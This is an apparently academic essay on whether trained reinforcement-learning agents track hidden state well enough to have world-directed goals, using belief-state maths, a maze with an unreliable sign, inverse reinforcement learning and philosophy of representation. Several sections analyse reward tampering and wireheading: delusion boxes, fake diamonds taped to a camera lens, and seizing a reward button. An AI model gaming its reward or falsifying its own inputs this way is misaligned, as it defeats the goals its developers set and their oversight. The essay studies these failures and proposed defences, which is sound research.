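# Do trained agents represent hidden state well enough to have goals about the world?

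## Hidden state, and two kinds of goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step, receives a numerical reward for some events, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In most environments, the agent can observe only part of the current state. A delivery robot's camera shows one corridor but not the next, and a card player sees one hand out of four. The hidden state is the part missing from the current observation.

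Hidden state makes it harder to say what an agent's goal is. We can describe the robot as wanting the parcel to be in room 12, or as wanting its camera to show a parcel in room 12. The first description seems to presuppose much more than the second, because the robot would have to keep track of where the parcel is when the camera points elsewhere.

### The decision process

The standard model of such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, together with three rules. The transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent never receives the state itself, only observations, and the observation probabilities $O(o \mid s)$ give the chance that it receives observation $o$ in state $s$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to what happens.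 The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent does have its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is the rule that turns histories into actions, and in a trained agent that rule is a neural network. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, call this the naive approach, because the agent does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing at random among actions helps a little, since the agent then sometimes does the right thing in each of those places. To act well in general, the agent needs memory.

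### A maze with an unreliable sign

In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker built a T-shaped maze to test how long a network could remember one fact. The agent starts at the foot of a corridor, where a "road sign" shows which arm of the junction at the far end holds the goal. After that, the corridor and the junction look the same wherever the goal is. The agent receives a reward of 4 for choosing the correct arm and −0.1 for choosing the wrong one. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst formalized the maze as a POMDP, with a treasure as the goal. Each state consists of the treasure's side (up or down) and the agent's position. A corridor of length 50 gives 102 non-terminal states but only four observations: "up" and "down" at the sign, "corridor", and "junction".

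In both versions the sign is always right. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time, and that before the agent looks, the treasure is equally likely to be on either side. The agent can now never be certain, and the useful quantity is its belief state: the probability distribution over states given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues show why the belief state deserves this central place. Once an agent has the correct belief state, no further detail about its past would help it earn more reward. The agent can also compute each belief $b'$ from the previous one, $b$, with Bayes' rule:

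$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action just taken. The factor $O(o \mid s')$ then raises the weight of states that made the new observation likely and lowers the weight of the others. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The treasure never moves, so for its side only the reweighting matters. If the sign points up, then

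$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

Now let the agent wait one step at the start and get a second reading, whose error is independent of the first. If it too points up, the 0.8 takes the place of the 0.5:

$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

The update is easier to see in odds. Each "up" multiplies the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 to 16:1, and a "down" would divide them by four. This assumes the readings are independent, since rereading one misprinted sign adds no evidence. A "corridor" observation is equally likely whichever side the treasure is on, so it leaves the odds unchanged, and the correct belief stays at 0.94 all the way along the corridor. An agent that should believe 0.94 and an agent that should believe 0.06 receive the same observations at every square there,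 and differ only in what they observed earlier.

A memoryless policy chooses correctly at the junction half the time whatever it does, so its expected reward is 1.95, ignoring discounting. The expected reward rises to 3.18 for an agent that remembers a single reading and follows it, and to about 3.76 after two agreeing readings.

In other environments the belief depends heavily on the transition term. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal and the only one that looks different. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of the other squares. It then moves east, but moves go the wrong way one time in ten. If it does not see the goal, its belief across the four squares becomes 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it still does not see the goal after a second move east, it assigns a probability of 0.736 to the last square. Although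 every square it has seen looks the same, the agent has learned where it probably is from its own movements and from not seeing the goal.

Their best-known example, the tiger problem, is similar to the unreliable sign. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is −100 for opening its door, +10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With no time limit, an agent that starts with no information about the tiger's location does best to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the side where it has heard the tiger less. An agent can follow that policy with a small counter, without representing probabilities, though anyone who knows the count can work out the belief from it.

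Trained networks are in a similar position. Exact beliefs take too much computation in most environments, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so in deep reinforcement learning the policy summarises the history in a learned vector of numbers. Training doesn't specify what that vector should contain. To find out what it does contain, researchers use a probe, a small model trained to read a variable off a network's internal activations. In the maze, they would run the agent through many episodes, record its activations halfway along the corridor, and compute the correct belief for each episode from the formula above. They would then fit, say, a linear function from activations to beliefs on some of the episodes and test it on the rest. Since the agent's observation halfway along is the same in every episode, a probe that predicts well must be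 using information the network has retained from the sign.

### Being at the treasure and seeing it

In the maze as Lambrechts and colleagues define it, the agent observes "junction" even after it steps into an arm, so it never sees the treasure. If we change the maze so that an agent that reaches the treasure receives an image of it, we can distinguish the goal of reaching the treasure from the goal of receiving the image.

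"Be at the treasure" is a world-directed goal. Whether an agent satisfies it depends on the state of the environment, so an agent standing on the treasure satisfies it even if its camera is broken. "See a picture of treasure" is an observation-level goal, which depends only on what the agent observes. An agent could satisfy it by looking at a good photograph of treasure hung in the empty arm.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a homely case of the first kind. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, probably in the kitchen and, since there is no noise, probably resting. Their happiness is one of Hibbard's motives, and Hibbard judges how they are doing from a mental model and not from any current sight or sound. Hibbard's formal proposal has the same shape. The agent infers a model $q$ of the environment from its history $h$, and scores the history by averaging over the hidden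 sequences of states $z$ that the model allows:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Let the utility be 1 at the treasure and 0 elsewhere. For an agent that has read the sign once and steps into the indicated arm with its camera off, the formula gives 0.8. The goal concerns the world, but the agent can only evaluate it through its history, because it has nothing else to go on. (That is also why one can often redescribe such an agent as having a goal about its observations.)

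The difference becomes clear once an agent can tamper with its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" through which an agent can rewrite its observations. In Hibbard's account of their argument, an agent that maximises observed reward gets the maximum at every step inside the box and less on average outside it, so it uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of full proofs, but they are convincing enough for the maze, where an agent that only wants the treasure image would paint one on its own lens. Someone who cares about the dogs has a reason to refuse a false feed from the kitchen, since it would spoil the model their care depends on.

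Having a goal also takes more than satisfying it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, observes that when goals concern states but an agent sees only observations, it can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. An agent that always turns upward reaches the treasure in half of all episodes, but it would be odd to conclude that it wants treasure. Cifuentes adds that for goals about observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The extreme case is an environment where every state produces the same observation.

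An observation-level goal can concern only the current observation or the whole history of observations. Among the agents that Ring and Orseau define, the reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from the reward in its latest observation, while the goal-seeking agent's utility depends on the whole sequence of observations so far. In the maze, "see the treasure image now" is a goal about the current observation, and "see the treasure image after a sign that pointed up" is a goal about the history. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has an example in which the agent earns its reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has been to the toilet first, and sitting down too early ends the episode with no reward. An agent with a goal about the history needs memory too, so evidence that a network remembers the sign does not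 by itself show that its goal is world-directed.

### Four things a goal can be about

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger draw a boundary between agent and environment and ask what an agent's utility function could take as input. The input could be environment states outside the boundary, the agent's internal states inside it, observations coming in, or actions going out. This adds goals about internal states and actions to those about observations and environment states, and an agent can combine any of the four types.

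| The goal is about | Xu and Hubinger's example | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | a machine that maximises the number of paperclips | being at the treasure |
| Observations | a game-playing agent that values the sight of its score | receiving the treasure image |
| Internal states | a bot that cares only about being happy | being in the memory state that normally follows a find |
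| Actions | "twitch-bot", which just wants to twitch | turning up at the junction |

Their observation type is narrower than "observation-level goal" as defined above. In their formula, an agent's utility is a sum of values, one per time step, and for an agent of the observation type each value depends only on that step's observation. The sofa goal does not fit because it also depends on an earlier visit, so expressing it in their terms would require an internal state that records that visit.

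Xu and Hubinger also assume that the agent explicitly maximises a utility function, so the four types are types of mechanism. It's far from obvious that every trained network contains such a mechanism. The maze-runner may just have a habit of turning the way the sign pointed. If so, the bottom row, with memory added, might describe it just as well as the top row does.

### Why trained networks raise the question

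Hibbard's designer writes the utility function, or at least a specification that the agent then matches against its learned model. Nobody does this for a trained network. The developer picks a reward, and training adjusts the network until its policy earns a lot of it. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of a developer who wants an apricot on a plate, and a human observer who presses a reward button on seeing one there. While the button and the apricot go together, the agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the button pressed or to put an apricot on the plate. Once it can easily make a fake apricot or take control of the button, it can earn the reward without putting a real apricot on the plate. More generally, Xu and Hubinger point out that knowing an agent is optimal for some reward is not enough to determine which type of goal it has.

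That leaves inferring the goal after the fact, from the agent's behaviour or its internals. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from actions, but the actions often identify the objective only partly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this problem from the agent's rewards to its model of the world. The problem gets worse if the investigator considers only one kind of goal. Suppose an investigator watches a maze-runner for a thousand episodes in which the treasure image appears only at the treasure, and fits a goal defined over positions. The goal fits the behaviour very well, so the investigator predicts that a photograph of the treasure in the other arm will make no difference. But if training produced a preference for the image, the agent will settle for the photograph. An investigator who considers only goals defined over observations can make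 the opposite mistake, predicting that an agent will stop at the photograph when it would have walked past it to a treasure in the dark.

The factual question is whether a network trained in a partially observable environment carries forward enough information about hidden state to distinguish situations where a given world-directed goal is satisfied from those where it isn't, and whether its actions depend on that information. In the maze, the question is whether anything in the network plays the role of the 0.8 when the agent is halfway along the corridor, and whether altering it would change the turn at the junction. The second question is whether it follows that a network without such information can only have goals about its observations.

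## What behaviour alone can show

An agent's behaviour alone can't show whether its goal concerns the treasure or only its own history, no matter how many situations we observe it in. This is because for every utility function over hidden states, there is a utility function over histories that leads to exactly the same choices.

### Two utilities, one set of choices

Hibbard's formula for scoring a history already contains the construction. Let $u(h, z)$ be the utility of a history $h$ together with the sequence of hidden states $z$ behind it. Averaging over the hidden sequences gives a utility that takes only the history as input:

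$$u'(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h)\, u(h, z)$$

Now take any policy $\pi$ and write out its expected utility:

$$E_\pi[u] = \sum_{h} P_\pi(h) \sum_{z} P(z \mid h)\, u(h, z) = \sum_{h} P_\pi(h)\, u'(h) = E_\pi[u']$$

The only step that needs a reason is leaving $\pi$ out of $P(z \mid h)$. The policy affects which histories occur, but it chooses actions from the history alone. Once we know the history, including the actions in it, we learn nothing more about the hidden states from knowing the policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under $u$ and $u'$, so the same policies are best under both.

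The same thing works one step at a time. If $b$ is the agent's belief state after history $h$, a reward $r(s, a)$ over states and actions becomes

$$r'(h, a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, r(s, a)$$

Baisero and Amato (2021) define this average in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* and note that it is the reward function of the decision process from the agent's perspective.

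Although $r'$ depends on the agent's beliefs, an agent that updates them correctly can't expect to get more reward by becoming overconfident that it is in a good state. Before the agent reads the 80% sign in the maze, it gives the upper arm a probability of 0.5. Afterwards the probability will be 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely. These average to 0.5, so the agent can't plan to become more optimistic about the upper arm by reading the sign. Reading it is still useful because the agent can then pick the more probable arm.

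Even if we describe the goal as one about the history, the agent still has to keep track of hidden state. Under $u'$, turning up is worth 0.8 after an "up" sign and 0.2 after a "down" sign, so an agent that maximises $u'$ has to remember which sign it saw until it reaches the junction. It needs only the part of the belief state that affects its decisions. It can forget how far along the corridor it is, for instance, because it can recognise when to turn from the "junction" observation. An agent that maximises $u$ needs the same part of the belief state.

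### The picture room

Some observation-level goals do lead to different choices. Take the version of the maze in which an agent that reaches the treasure receives an image of it, while an empty arm still gives the observation "junction". Add a third exit at the junction, leading to a room that always displays a picture of treasure, and let the picture produce exactly the same image as the real thing. The agent knows all this, and has read the sign once, pointing up. The expected value of each exit then depends on the goal:

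| Goal | Upper arm | Lower arm | Picture room |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the treasure image now | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Be at the treasure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| History-based twin of "be at the treasure" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The formula for $u'$ gives the twin's values. A history that ends with turning up and receiving the image has value 1, because only the treasure produces that image in the upper arm. A history that ends with entering the picture room and receiving the image has value 0, because the treasure is never there.

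These two histories contain the same sequence of observations: "up", "corridor" many times, "junction", image. They differ only in what the agent did at the junction, so the twin has to depend on actions as well as observations. It is an observation-level goal only if we count the agent's own actions as observations. Hibbard also gives actions an essential role, since a utility function that ignored them could not take account of an agent having blocked its own view.

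An agent that chooses the upper arm can't be pursuing any goal about its current observation. Let the image be worth $x$ and "junction" be worth $y$. The upper arm is worth $0.8x + 0.2y$ and the picture room is worth $x$, so the upper arm beats the picture room only if $y$ is greater than $x$. But in that case the lower arm, at $0.2x + 0.8y$, is better still. If $x$ and $y$ are equal, all three exits tie. The earlier observations can't change this, since they are the same whichever exit the agent takes.

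Alex Turner makes a more general argument of this kind in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, from a reward designer's point of view. Even a wise and moral judge who could consider each image from the agent's camera for as long as necessary would lack the information to score it well, because many states of the world produce the same image. An image of people dying, for example, might be real or perfectly faked. Similarly, a reward for blue pixels need not lead an agent to look at blue objects if it can show itself a solid blue image forever. Turner concludes that we can't call a reward function good or bad without considering the environment it operates in. In the maze, a reward for the treasure image works well only when there is no picture room.

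Turner's argument covers farsighted agents that see only part of their world and are rewarded based on the latest observation or the latest few. It doesn't cover methods that grade whole trajectories, and Turner expects the problem to ease when observations are rich. Richer observations would also matter in the picture room. If the agent could see a frame around the picture, the goal "see unframed treasure" would lead it to the upper arm, even though that goal is only about the current observation. To rule out such goals, an investigator needs a picture that is very hard to tell from real treasure.

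### The delusion box

The process that produces an agent's observations is part of the agent's environment. Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets the agent control what it observes, because each of its actions includes a choice of how the box will alter its observations.

For an agent that maximises observed reward between 0 and 1, they work out how confident it must be that the box exists. Call that probability $p$, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$, since it gives a reward of 1 whenever it exists. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1 - p)$, even if we generously assume a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

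$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

With $\bar{r} = 0.5$, the threshold is two thirds. It rises to five sixths when $\bar{r} = 0.8$, because an agent that already does well has less to gain and so needs more confidence.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also uses the box, although its utility depends on the whole sequence of observations. It values reaching its goal half as much for every step of delay. If it could forge the required observations in three steps but would need six to get them genuinely, a one-in-eight probability that the box exists would be enough for it to try forging them. This agent has memory and a goal about its history, but its utility doesn't depend on its own actions, so a forged sequence counts as much as a genuine one. Their prediction-seeking agent uses the box too, to feed itself inputs that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility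 by ruling out possible environments, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from observations it has written itself.

Hibbard responds by computing utility from a learned model of the environment. His main example has three hidden yes/no variables. The agent observes two of them, and its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also switch on a delusion box and set both observations to any values.

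The agent first has to discover that a third variable exists. The two observations usually cycle through a sequence of seven configurations, which two yes/no variables could not generate alone. When the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so something outside the agent must be storing its place. Once the agent has a model with three variables, it can work out the unobserved one from what it saw a moment ago. But at each step the environment has a 1% chance of departing from the cycle. The agent leaves the box off because inside it, it would miss these departures, its estimates would get worse, and its expected utility would fall towards the 0.5 it could get by guessing.

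In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random, so an agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. With the box on, it would average 0.5.

This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose box-using agents have utilities that depend only on observations. Hibbard's utility is still a function of the history, but that history includes actions, so the agent has a record of switching on the box. His utility therefore has the same form as the history-based twin in the maze.

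Hibbard acknowledges the proposal's limits. Two examples don't establish that a broad class of agents would avoid the box. The agent's reason for avoiding it also disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking. (A maze-runner that had read a perfectly reliable sign and could count its steps would lose nothing by painting treasure on its lens for the rest of the trip.) The designer also has to specify the relevant variable before the agent has learned its model. The specification might match nothing in the model, or several things, so the method needs some prior knowledge of the environment. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard adds that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail badly in much simpler ways than by deluding itself, just as someone who mistakes a pistol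 for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### History-based goals fit too much

An agent that refuses both the picture room and the delusion box has passed a fairly demanding test, but a goal about its history still fits everything it did. Such a goal fits any deterministic policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows this with a grid where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees four tiles at a time and can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, the agent does best by covering its lens with fakes and then visiting the area. But one can also write a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has gone up, then right, and then stopped, which is the correct solution. One can do the same for any deterministic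 policy by rewarding the agent as long as its history is one that the policy would have produced.

The paper uses this as an existence proof and acknowledges that such a reward would be useless in practice, since it would usually be easier to program the policy directly. But the result also means that if we allow every function of the history as a possible goal, no behaviour can count against the claim that an agent's goal is about its history. For example, the maze-runner that always turns up, ignoring the sign, is optimal for the goal "have turned up at the junction". We therefore learn nothing about the agent from finding that such a goal fits its behaviour.

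The agent's choices don't show which of the two descriptions it is following. An investigator could still reasonably prefer the world-directed description as the more useful one, because it is shorter and will often lead to better predictions. "Be at the treasure" applies in a maze with ten arms or a broken sign, whereas the corresponding $u'$ has to assign a separate value to every history in each maze.

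### Changing the agent's model

The derivation of $u'$ used a single model, $P$, but $u$ and $u'$ still lead to the same choices after the agent learns something new, as long as its prior already allowed for it. Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that the sign is right 80% of the time, and gives a 10% chance that the sign was mounted backwards and is right only 20% of the time. In the first episode, after an "up" sign, the probability that the treasure is in the upper arm is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If the agent then finds the treasure opposite the sign in five episodes in a row, each one multiplies the odds of a backwards sign by four, from 1:9 to 1024:9. After another "up" sign, the probability that the treasure is in the upper arm is only about 0.21.

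Both agents switch to the lower arm at the same moment. From the start, $u'$ gave a history with five misleading signs a different value from a history with none. Hibbard similarly notes that the framework already includes improving predictions from past interactions, so the agent doesn't have to decide separately to modify itself.

The two goals lead to different behaviour when the agent's model changes for a reason that is not in the history. Suppose a developer edits the agent so that it believes the picture room contains real treasure. If the agent wants to be at the treasure, it recalculates with the new model, values the room at 1 and the upper arm at 0.8, and enters the room. But if its goal is the old $u'$, a history that ends in the picture room still has a value of 0, so the agent still chooses the upper arm. Retraining the agent on misleading data could have the same effect, as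 long as the retraining leaves no trace in the history that $u'$ evaluates.

Not every change of model separates them. Suppose the developer instead makes the agent read the sign backwards. After an "up" sign, both agents now expect to find the treasure image in the lower arm with probability 0.8, so both turn down. The image means the same thing under the old and new models, which differ only in where it is likely to appear. If the camera is off, there is no image, and $u'$ still gives 0.8 for turning up after an "up" sign because that number was calculated from the old model. In that case, only the world-directed agent switches to turning down.

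A defender of the history-based description can always use the edited model to calculate a new $u'$ that fits the new behaviour. But they have to say that the agent's goal changed when the developer edited only a belief. On the world-directed description, the goal stayed the same and the agent acted on its new belief. This seems to be an advantage of the world-directed description, provided the edit changed only beliefs. That is hard to know if the developer made the edit by retraining, which can change goals too.

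A goal that depends on a learned model can change when the model encodes the same belief differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If a fixed reward function uses the first number, replacing one model with the other reverses the agent's preferences, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. The agent keeps its goal only if the reward function tracks which part of the model represents which part of the world. The problem of attaching a goal to the right variable in the first place is known as the pointers problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats the mismatch between an agent's utility function and its definition as a problem separate from self-delusion.

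### Inferring rewards under partial observability

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, assume that the agent acts optimally and that the investigator knows the whole POMDP except for the reward. The investigator also has either the agent's policy or records of its actions and observations. The investigator can use the known transition and observation probabilities to calculate what the agent should have believed at each step, then look for a reward $R(s, a)$ that makes its actions optimal given those beliefs.

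The reward affects the value of an action through the same average as before, $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$. This makes the value of a policy linear in the reward, so "the expert's policy is at least as good as this alternative" is a linear constraint. But there are infinitely many alternatives, so one of Choi and Kim's methods checks only policies that deviate from the expert's in a single step, at beliefs the expert reaches. A small policy with two memory states, two actions and two observations has 16 such alternatives. Even if a reward passes all these checks, a policy that differs more could still have a higher value than the expert's under that reward.

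Even if we checked every alternative, many rewards would still fit the behaviour. In the original maze with an 80% sign, let the reward be $x$ in the correct arm and $y$ in the wrong one. Following the sign is optimal whenever $x$ is at least as large as $y$. Bakker's rewards of 4 and −0.1 satisfy this, but so do 1 and 0, or 0 and 0. Choi and Kim note that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Among the rewards that fit, they prefer those that make the expert's policy better than other policies by a large margin and that are zero for most states and actions. These preferences are sensible, but they and the assumption that the reward is about states come from the investigator, not from the expert's behaviour.

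A series of choices can show more than a single refusal about how much an agent values the picture. Let the treasure be worth 1 to the agent, an empty arm 0, and the picture some unknown amount $v$. An agent that prefers the upper arm after an 80% sign shows only that $v$ is at most 0.8. If it still refuses the picture when the sign is right only 60% of the time, $v$ is at most 0.6. If it refuses even when the sign is useless, the bound is 0.5 with two equally likely arms and 0.1 with ten. Such a series can therefore show that an agent cares little about the picture for its own sake.

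Investigators can also go wrong by leaving memory out of the reward. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a simulated office. When the expert walked to a single location, two standard methods recovered a reward that led to the right behaviour. Both failed on four tasks that depended on the past, such as fetching coffee before going to the office or visiting four places in order. The expert's position didn't reveal whether it already had the coffee, so a reward based only on the current observation couldn't produce the right behaviour. Saqur and colleagues' own method first learned a small state machine that tracks progress through the task, then fitted a reward to pairs of machine state and observation. It succeeded on all four tasks. This is good evidence that the expert's behaviour was not aimed at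 its current observation, but it doesn't establish whether the expert aimed to deliver coffee or to have a history of observations typical of delivering coffee.

Choi and Kim make the strong assumption that the expert knows the true model. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* uses the same assumption to learn about the model itself, because the actions of an expert who acts optimally on the true model carry information about it. But an agent may be wrong about its environment, and then its mistakes can look like odd preferences. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, drop the assumption and infer the agent's model and its reward together. They require only that the agent acts optimally given its own model.

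Daptardar and colleagues tried this on simulated agents that steer towards a "firefly", a target that flashes briefly and then disappears. The agent gets a reward if it stops close enough to the target, so it must keep estimating where the target is from noisy information about its own movement. The researchers first trained policies for a range of possible models and rewards, then searched for the combination that made the observed actions most likely. They recovered the agents' true parameters to within the error expected from limited data. Their moment-by-moment reconstruction of the agents' beliefs also closely matched the real ones.

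This is impressive, since the method had no access to those beliefs. But it worked because the investigators already knew the task's structure and had only a few numbers to estimate. They acknowledge that inferring a model and a reward together is ill-posed in general, and that a good fit to a real animal would not prove that the animal's policy belongs to the class they considered. The reward in that class depends on the distance to the firefly, so the method assumes the goal is world-directed and estimates only its details.

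The picture room shows what goes wrong without such constraints. An agent that enters it may want the image, or it may want treasure and be 90% sure that the room contains some. An investigator can sometimes tell these apart by offering to reveal, for a fee, whether the treasure in the room is real. An agent that wants the image has no use for the answer. An agent that wants treasure currently expects 0.9 from entering the room. With the answer, it could enter if the treasure is real and take the upper arm if not, for an expected $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$, so it should pay up to 0.08. The test fails if the agent is certain about the room, because it would then have no use for the answer even if it wanted treasure. The agent's history-based twin would also pay up to 0.08.

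## What representing hidden state well enough requires

The agent's behaviour doesn't settle what its goal is, so investigators also look inside the network. They can easily over-interpret what they find, because almost any network that has processed the sign will carry some trace of it. The table gives six standards for deciding whether such a trace represents where the treasure is. The sign is right 80% of the time, and "value" means what a probe reads from the activations as the network's estimate of the treasure's side.

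| Standard | Requirement | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe predicts the variable better from the activations than from the current observation | Halfway along the corridor, the probe recovers the correct belief, 0.8 or 0.2 | The probe gives 0.5 in every episode |
| Constancy | Histories that support the same belief give the same value, and identical observations give different values when the beliefs should differ | Three "up" readings and one "down" give the same value as two "up" readings | The value depends only on the last reading |
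| Use | The agent's action depends on the value | With the value erased, the agent picks the right arm half the time | With the value erased, the agent turns as before |
| Error | The agent can be wrong about the variable and act on the mistake | A misleading sign sends the agent into the empty arm, unless it glimpses the treasure first | The value still matches the sign after the glimpse |
| Relevance | The value concerns the variable in the supposed goal, including how the agent's actions would change it | The agent expects a lever that moves the treasure to the other arm to turn 0.8 into 0.2 | The network tracks only the agent's distance from the junction |
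| Reach | The other standards hold outside the training conditions | In a corridor twice as long as any in training, the value lasts until the junction | The value fades once the corridor exceeds the training length |

Each standard is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say the same of their four requirements for belief in language models (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use). How fully an agent must meet the standards depends on the choices it faces. Suppose the junction has a third exit with a guaranteed prize worth 0.9 times as much as the treasure. After one "up" reading, the upper arm's expected value is 0.8, so the agent should take the prize. After two, it is 0.94, so the agent should enter the upper arm. A network that stores only which arm is more likely can choose correctly in the original maze but not in this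 one.

### Information about the treasure, and about the sign

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by Harding, proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding calls these criteria building blocks for a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. The paper's examples are mostly grammatical, such as whether a language model treats "waltzes" as a noun or a verb.

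Harding's test for information is whether one can train a probe that does well on new cases. Let $Z$ be the treasure's side, $h$ the activations, and $L$ the probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which is high when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. Then

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

where $I$ is the information that the activations carry about the side and $H$ is uncertainty, both in bits. Before the agent reads the sign, the uncertainty is 1 bit. One reading reduces it to 0.72 bits, so an agent with a perfect memory of that reading has only 0.28 bits of information about the treasure. A probe that guesses the treasure's side from those activations will be right 80% of the time at best, however good the network is. It is therefore fairer to grade the probe against the correct belief than against the treasure's actual location.

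Carrying information about something is a weak standard for representing it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that smoke carries information about fire when it explains why probes matter to philosophers who base representation on information. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories relying on information alone don't fully explain error and tend to assign content to the wrong point in the causal chain. The maze shows the second problem. Activations that hold 0.28 bits about the treasure hold a full bit about which way the sign pointed, so if information were the only standard, we would have to say they represent the sign.

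### Why the value might be about the treasure

Philosophers call this the distality problem. Garson introduces it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* by asking why a mental representation is about a snake rather than the snake-shaped pattern it causes on the retina. Similarly, a toad has midbrain cells that respond to worms, but only by way of worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so it isn't obvious why their activity means "worm".

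Karen Neander answers that one of these responses is a means to the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Natural selection favoured toads that responded to the retinal pattern because they thereby responded to worms, and not the other way round. Similarly, training strengthened the maze-runner's response to the sign because that was a means of responding to the side the treasure was on. By this test, the maze-runner represents the treasure's side rather than the sign, but the test may be too easy to pass. A network that just copies the sign into memory would pass, as would one that combines several kinds of evidence, because the test depends on why training produced the response and not on how the network would handle new evidence.

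Peter Schulte objects that Neander's rule can also be too permissive. In his example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at the red ones because they need potassium. As Garson reports the argument, Neander's rule allows the toad's visual state to mean "potassium-rich snack", although Neander wants such states to represent only visible surface properties.

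Schulte's own solution uses perceptual constancy. As a tennis ball approaches, its image on the retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. Many different retinal images produce the same representation, and they have the ball's actual size in common. Tyler Burge gives constancy a larger role. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge holds that constancies distinguish perception from the mere registration of stimuli. The same retinal stimulation is compatible with many possible causes, so a visual system has to do more than register it to represent one of them. Burge considers constancies sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

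Applying this idea to hidden state requires two changes. First, the agent must also distinguish situations that look identical, such as the corridor after an "up" sign and after a "down" sign. Treating two histories as the same when they require different predictions or actions is called aliasing.

The standard also has to compare beliefs instead of actual states. If the treasure is up and one agent has read "up" while another has read "down", their internal values should differ even though the hidden state is the same. Three "up" readings and one "down" support the same belief as two "up" readings, since both give odds of 16:1. The network may still record the number of readings somewhere, as long as the value that guides its turn is the same in both cases.

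A more demanding test would use different kinds of evidence. In some episodes the agent would see a sign, and in others it would hear a sound from the correct arm. If a probe fitted only to the sign episodes also gives the correct belief in the sound episodes, the value is not just a record of the sign. Requiring two kinds of evidence is still a fairly weak test. Nicholas Shea's theory of representation requires a system to produce its behaviour in response to a range of inputs, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a plant that closes its flowers in response to either temperature or light is already minimally robust by that measure.

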